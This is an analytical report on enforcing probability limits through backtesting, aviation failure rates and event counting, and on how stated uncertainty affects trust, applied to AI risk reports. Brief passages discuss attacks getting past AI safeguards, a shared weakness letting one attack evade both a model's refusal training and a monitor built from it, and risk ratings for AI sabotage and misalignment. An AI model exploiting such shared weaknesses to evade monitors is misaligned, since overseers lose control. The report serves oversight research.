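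Supervisors use the count to adjust how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the requirement was based on value-at-risk multiplied by three. A bank with up to four exceptions was in the green zone and kept that multiplier. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor would normally add between 0.40 and 0.85 to the multiplier unless the bank showed that its model was sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier generally rose to four automatically.

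The Committee chose three zones because no single cutoff would catch most inaccurate models without flagging many accurate ones. The next table uses the Committee's figures to give the probability of landing in each zone. The last column, which was calculated separately, shows the average capital requirement relative to that of a bank with an accurate model. That calculation assumes that profits and losses follow a bell curve and that the supervisor applies every increase but takes no other action.

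| Share of days the estimate really covers | Green | Yellow | Red | Average capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% | 100 |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 96 |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 96 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 91 |

An accurate model rarely incurs a severe penalty. But a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions still has a 44% chance of being in the green zone, because a year of data is too little to detect a doubling reliably.

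The last column shows that a bank can need less capital if it understates its risk. Its multiplier rises but applies to a smaller estimate. At 95% coverage, the estimate is about 29% too low, and the multiplier can rise by at most a third, which isn't enough to make up the difference. At 90% coverage, the figure in the last column would fall to about 72. Supervisors therefore need another penalty, and the most important is their power to stop a bank from using its model. The Committee told them to consider this for severe problems. A later version of the framework from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) keeps the same zones and sets multipliers of 1.50 to 2.00, so the largest increase is still a third.

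Banks also had discretion over how to measure risk, since they built the models. Supervisors could let them compare the models' estimates with actual trading results or with results calculated as if the bank had not traded during the day. Including fee income in the actual results could hide losses that the model had failed to predict. In the yellow zone, a bank could try to persuade its supervisor that its exceptions were bad luck.

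In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded an internal limit on value-at-risk. The bank then introduced a new model that cut the estimate by about half, which brought the office back under the limit while its positions kept growing. A US Senate investigation later described the episode and put the office's losses at more than $6 billion. Supervisors face the same problem when a bank can replace the model used to calculate a regulated number.

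Backtesting also gives little information about the size of the worst losses. Suppose a bank's trading strategy makes a small profit on most days but has a 0.5% chance each day of losing $1 billion. Its value-at-risk could be zero, because it loses money on fewer than 1% of days. The bank would average 1.25 exceptions a year, losing $1.25 billion on those days. It would still have a 99% chance of being in the green zone. The Committee told supervisors to treat large exceptions as more worrying, but the standard increases depend only on the number of exceptions.

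### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation regulators cannot count catastrophic failures in the same way, because the limit is so low. Confirming the American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

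Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and can fly safely with either one. If each fails once in 50,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is (1/50,000)², or 0.4 in a billion. That meets the target, and testers can check the failure rate of one computer in about 150,000 hours of operation, spread over many units.

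The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If 1% of computer failures had a cause that disabled both computers, such as a shared power fault, the combined rate would be at least 200 in a billion. Regulators therefore also require designs in which no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Every copy of a program can contain the same mistake, so for software they rely mainly on prescribed design, review and testing procedures rather than a calculated failure rate. Investigators also study incidents that could have become accidents.

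These measures can fail when an assumption is wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could cause software to push the nose down repeatedly. The company's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. That assumption was too optimistic, so the aircraft was less safe than the target implied. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

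### How many events a regulator needs

A regulator that relies on counting needs enough events to distinguish a breach from bad luck. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a company that is exactly at the limit, and a 90% chance of catching one with twice the permitted rate. If failures are rare and independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. At the limit, the regulator should then expect about 13 failures. It would find a breach at 20 or more, which has about a 4% chance of happening at the limit and about a 90% chance at twice the rate. The number of trials it needs is therefore roughly

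n = 13/p,

where p is the permitted probability. For a 1% limit, n is about 1,300. Banks would need more than five years of daily results to meet this standard, which explains why a single year of backtesting misses so many bad models.

Besides enough trials, the regulator needs a fixed definition of failure, a complete record of failures and trials, and reasonably independent outcomes. Six exceptions caused by one market shock provide much less evidence about the model than six unrelated ones. The Committee allowed for clusters of exceptions produced by a sudden change in markets, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

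When there are too few events to count, the regulator has to rely on the calculation. Before anyone sees the result, someone other than the company should set the method, the main assumptions and the summary statistic that will be compared with the limit. The company must keep a record complete enough for the regulator to repeat the calculation with different inputs, and the regulator needs the power to withhold approval. EPA had all of these safeguards in New Mexico. In the flounder case, the court could do without a prescribed method only because both sides accepted the same figure.

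A regulator can prove from a calculation that a limit was breached without being able to prove whether the calculated probability is right. EPA could have rejected the repository if its average curve had failed, but it had no way to learn whether the true chance of a release was 5% or 15%. It can enforce the calculation it prescribed, but this protects the public only to the extent that the calculation describes the site accurately.

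### Which AI quantities meet these conditions

The table applies the counting rule to four AI quantities. The limits are invented to show the scale of evidence required.

| Quantity | Example limit | Evidence needed to catch a doubling | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failures | 1 in 1,000 harmful requests | 13,000 requests | One method of attack may work every time |
| Serious incidents | 1 in 10 million conversations | 130 million conversations | The company may not notice them |
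| Test scores outside a 90% forecast range | 1 in 10 forecasts | About 110 forecasts | The company can give very wide ranges |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 per company per year | 130,000 company-years | Too few events, even over centuries |

Safeguard failures are the easiest to count, because testers can send thousands of harmful requests in a day. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate and check it with tests the developer had not seen. But the requests may not be independent. If testers send 1,000 requests with each of 13 attack methods, and each method nearly always works or nearly always fails, they have closer to 13 observations than 13,000. The measured rate also depends on which attacks the testers choose, and real attackers will use whichever method works best. A limit on the failure rate would therefore be enforceable for a specified set of attacks, which the regulator would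 have to keep updating. SaferAI's reviewers found that companies have made little use of such limits.

Incident rates can cover problems that testers did not think of, since the incidents come from real use. A regulator would need to define an incident and require companies to report the number of incidents and the amount of use. But a company that monitors its systems less will find fewer incidents and appear safer. Anti-doping authorities solved a similar problem by requiring every laboratory to meet a minimum quality of measurement. An AI regulator could likewise set a minimum standard of monitoring and check a sample of each company's logs.

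Forecasts of test scores suit this approach because the results are known soon after the forecast. Before training a model, a company could publish a 90% range for its score on each of several dangerous-capability tests. If the company's forecasts were well calibrated, about one score in ten would fall outside its range. With 20 forecasts, a regulator could order a review after five misses. A well-calibrated company would have about a 4% chance of triggering a review, while one whose ranges contained only 70% of scores would have about a 76% chance. The regulator would also have to penalise wide ranges, to discourage forecasts such as "between 0 and 100%". Scores for the same model tend to rise and fall together, so the regulator would need forecasts for several models before drawing a firm conclusion.

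This kind of scoring would show whether a company understands its own progress, but not whether the tests measure danger or whether a company that predicts ordinary scores well can also predict a catastrophe.

Regulators can't enforce a limit on the probability of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes. If ten companies each had a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, collecting 130,000 company-years of evidence would take 13,000 years. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence that a company had exceeded its limit, since ten compliant companies would have at most about a 1% chance of causing one in a decade. By then, the finding would be useful only for assigning blame, and a $1 million fine under California's law would be trivial compared with the damage.

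A regulator would therefore have to prescribe a calculation, as EPA did, but much of what made that approach workable is missing for AI. The repository stays in one place, and scientists can measure the salt around it. An AI developer may replace its model in less time than EPA took to decide on DOE's application, which was about a year and a half. Aviation's method of combining component failures isn't easy to apply to AI either, because AI safeguards may share weaknesses. An attack that gets past a model's training to refuse harmful requests may also get past a monitor built from the same model.

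Estimates of AI risk are also much closer to any plausible limit than the repository's results were. EPA's revised inputs tripled the calculated releases from the repository without changing the verdict. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic spans a factor of 70. A regulator that repeated such a calculation with its own inputs could easily reach the opposite verdict, with little evidence that its inputs were better.

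The regulator could still prescribe the scenarios, the number of attackers and the summary statistic to use, much as EPA prescribed the drilling assumptions. Outsiders could then check a company's calculation and prove that it exceeded a limit. But to be accurate, the regulator would have to describe the result as a score under stated assumptions, because a company whose calculation came out at 1 in 20,000 would pass even if the real chance of a catastrophe were many times higher.

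## Experiments on how people read stated uncertainty

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they expect people to trust a number less when it comes with a range. In experiments with members of the public, ranges lowered trust only slightly, and vague verbal warnings lowered it more. People also disagree widely about what words such as "unlikely" mean, which is a problem for Anthropic's purely verbal risk ratings. The experiments are weaker evidence about regulators and company boards, since no participant had to decide whether something had crossed a limit.

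### Ranges, verbal warnings and trust

The main evidence comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Every text gave a point estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group saw only this estimate, and another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.5 with the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal warning. The drop for the range was not statistically significant.

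The next table combines the four online experiments and shows how far each format moved people's answers, in standard deviations, compared with a point estimate alone.

| | Range beside the estimate | Verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the range trusted the number about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of the group that didn't see it. For the verbal warning, the equivalent was the 29th percentile.

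The comparison isn't quite even, because the verbal warning gave readers less information than the numerical range. The range in the unemployment text put the possible error at about 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" set no limit, so it was sensible for readers of the verbal warning to trust the number less.

Small changes in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the number. Trust fell by roughly a third of a standard deviation when people saw the same range without the point estimate, or saw it as "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, but it did not make readers notice any uncertainty either.

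The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The finding therefore isn't limited to narrow ranges. But unemployment fell at both ends of the range, whereas the two ends of a range for an AI test result can support opposite conclusions about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In the fourth experiment, which used a national sample and figures on migration, people with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the number less overall, but the range affected their trust no more than anyone else's. However, Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws influenced how they interpreted an ambiguous range. A company and its critics could therefore both trust an interval and still disagree about which part of it to take seriously.

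In the BBC test, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article from October 2019. Some saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no significant effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7. An AI company reporting on its own product might start with less trust.

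*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) had similar results to the earlier study, with a larger sample. The 10,519 participants saw statistics about COVID-19. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. Several researchers worked on both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

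People should trust a number less when it is poorly measured. But in the second experiment, Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range without significantly changing how uncertain people thought the number was. People noticed the range but apparently took little account of its size. An interval of 3% to 56% from ten runs of a hacking test might therefore leave much the same impression as one of 17% to 24% from 500 runs. A company could add a sentence explaining what the range implies, such as "this result is too imprecise to show whether the success rate is above 20%", though the experiments did not test whether this would help.

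### What people think "unlikely" means

Many organisations express probabilities in words rather than numbers. *Verbal probabilities* says they often do this to avoid false precision. That is a reasonable aim when an expert has only a rough idea of the probability, but a wide numerical range would also convey this, and readers would be less likely to misunderstand it. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. People's interpretations also depend on how severe the outcome is, so "unlikely" may suggest a different probability for an infection than for a death.

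The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability words in numbers. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a study in which the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people in 24 countries and 17 languages interpret these words. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report containing "likely", "very likely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". For each, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the authors had in mind. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

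The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people definitions of probability terms in a separate table helped only slightly. Some people even put the terms in the wrong order. When Budescu and colleagues instead printed the numerical range beside the term in the sentence, people's estimates matched the official meanings more closely and they distinguished better between the terms. This suggests that in a company's risk report, a number next to each rating would be much more useful than a glossary at the back.

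The standard scales would not suit catastrophic risks, however. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several, which don't fully match. "Very likely" means 90% to 95% for EFSA and 90% to 100% for the IPCC. The top category on both scales starts at 99%, and such scales are usually symmetrical, so the bottom category covers everything up to 1%. Righetti's estimate of a 0.15% yearly chance of a deliberate engineered epidemic would fall in that category, and so would a risk a thousand times smaller. A scale for catastrophes would need several categories below 1%, each perhaps a tenth of the one above.

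### Anthropic's ratings

The summary of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rates four risks without such a scale or any probabilities beside the ratings. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", the risks from sabotage by AI models and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below these ratings, it wrote that risks were "low" for all four, so even within the summary "low" can include "very low".

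Anthropic was more specific about severity, explaining that a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe might mean a proportional increase of 50% or more. But readers can't work out how much risk that adds without knowing the starting probability.

The table shows how Anthropic's rating for misaligned AI changed over about a year. The February report called this category sabotage, and the August report called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the ratings may not cover exactly the same risk.

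| Assessment | Main model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

The earliest wording comes from Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen, but it didn't change its "very low" rating until August. A reader who compared only the labels would have missed the April increase and couldn't tell whether the August one was larger.

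Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the August change. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents. According to the August report, the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The company may therefore have become less sure of its estimate without raising its best guess by much.

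Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk rating, because it can raise the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the earlier example of a catastrophe with a median probability of 0.1% a year and a 95th percentile of 2%, the mean was 0.52%. With a 95th percentile of 0.5%, it would have been only about 0.16%. Someone who saw only that the rating had changed from "very low" to "low" couldn't tell whether uncertainty had risen this much or the best guess had tripled. Anthropic had avoided this problem in its February rating for novel weapons by stating the level of risk and the uncertainty separately.

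Verbal probabilities are also hard to combine. Anthropic called severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely" in August, and also argued that catastrophic harm from this general kind of misalignment was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". By the IPCC's definition, "very unlikely" allows a probability of up to 10%. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, and such misalignment would otherwise cause a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as 4%, which few people would call low. If Anthropic meant 0.1% by "very unlikely", the chance would be 0.04%. Anthropic probably meant something closer to the smaller figure, but its wording is consistent with both.

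Some readers misunderstood the rating. SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) that this category "encompasses smaller hazards" than weapons. But in February Anthropic had described the potential harm as "in range of the very top risks" it was concerned about. A low chance of a global catastrophe calls for a very different response than the same chance of a small accident.

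Verbal ratings can make experts appear to agree when they don't. METR disputed parts of Anthropic's case on automated research but agreed in both its reviews that the risk was low. If Anthropic took "low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and METR took it to mean 1 in 100, their estimates would differ by a factor of 100, and they might not notice.

### Manski's case against false certainty

The economist Charles Manski has a different objection, that exact predictions hide how much they depend on weak assumptions. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) uses "incredible" literally, to mean "not believable". One of its examples is the Congressional Budget Office's prediction in March 2010 that President Obama's health care legislation would reduce the US federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The result depended on how employers, insurers and patients would respond to a long and complicated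 law. The office gave no range, and journalists widely repeated the figure without qualification. Manski thinks the office should publish ranges with such predictions.

The usual objection to ranges is that officials need one number to act on. Manski repeats a story, possibly apocryphal, in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a range and Johnson replies, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." A more serious version of the objection concerns Congress, whose budget rules require a definite figure. Both parties generally accept the one from the Congressional Budget Office, but if the office published a range, each party might use the end that suited it. Manski accepts that the convention of using a single figure has some value, but he worries that it could collapse if people stopped believing the figures.

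The experiments on trust can't settle this disagreement, because most participants were members of the public who read a statistic and rated it with nothing at stake. A regulator has more expertise and more time, but also has to defend a decision against a company's lawyers. A judge may have to choose between two experts' ranges, and a board may prefer whichever interpretation allows a release. To learn how regulators, judges and board members use ranges, researchers could show them the same test result in different formats and ask whether safeguards should apply.

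Part of the objection can be answered without an experiment. Officials need a decision, and they can reach one from a range if they have a rule. Under minimax regret, a rule Manski has studied, they choose the option whose worst possible mistake costs least. Suppose needless safeguards would cost $100 million, a missed crossing would cost $400 million, and experts agree only that the probability of a crossing is between 5% and 40%. At 5%, adding safeguards has an expected loss of $95 million and doing nothing has one of $20 million, so adding them is a $75 million mistake. At 40%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $160 million and adding safeguards has one of $60 million, so doing nothing is a $100 million mistake. Officials following the rule would therefore add safeguards, because $75 million is the smaller of the two worst mistakes.

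When there are only two options, as here, this rule always gives the same answer as applying the cost-ratio rule to the midpoint of the range. The midpoint is 22.5%, just above the 20% at which safeguards become worthwhile. This would have given Johnson a single number, and anyone who had the range could have checked how it was calculated.
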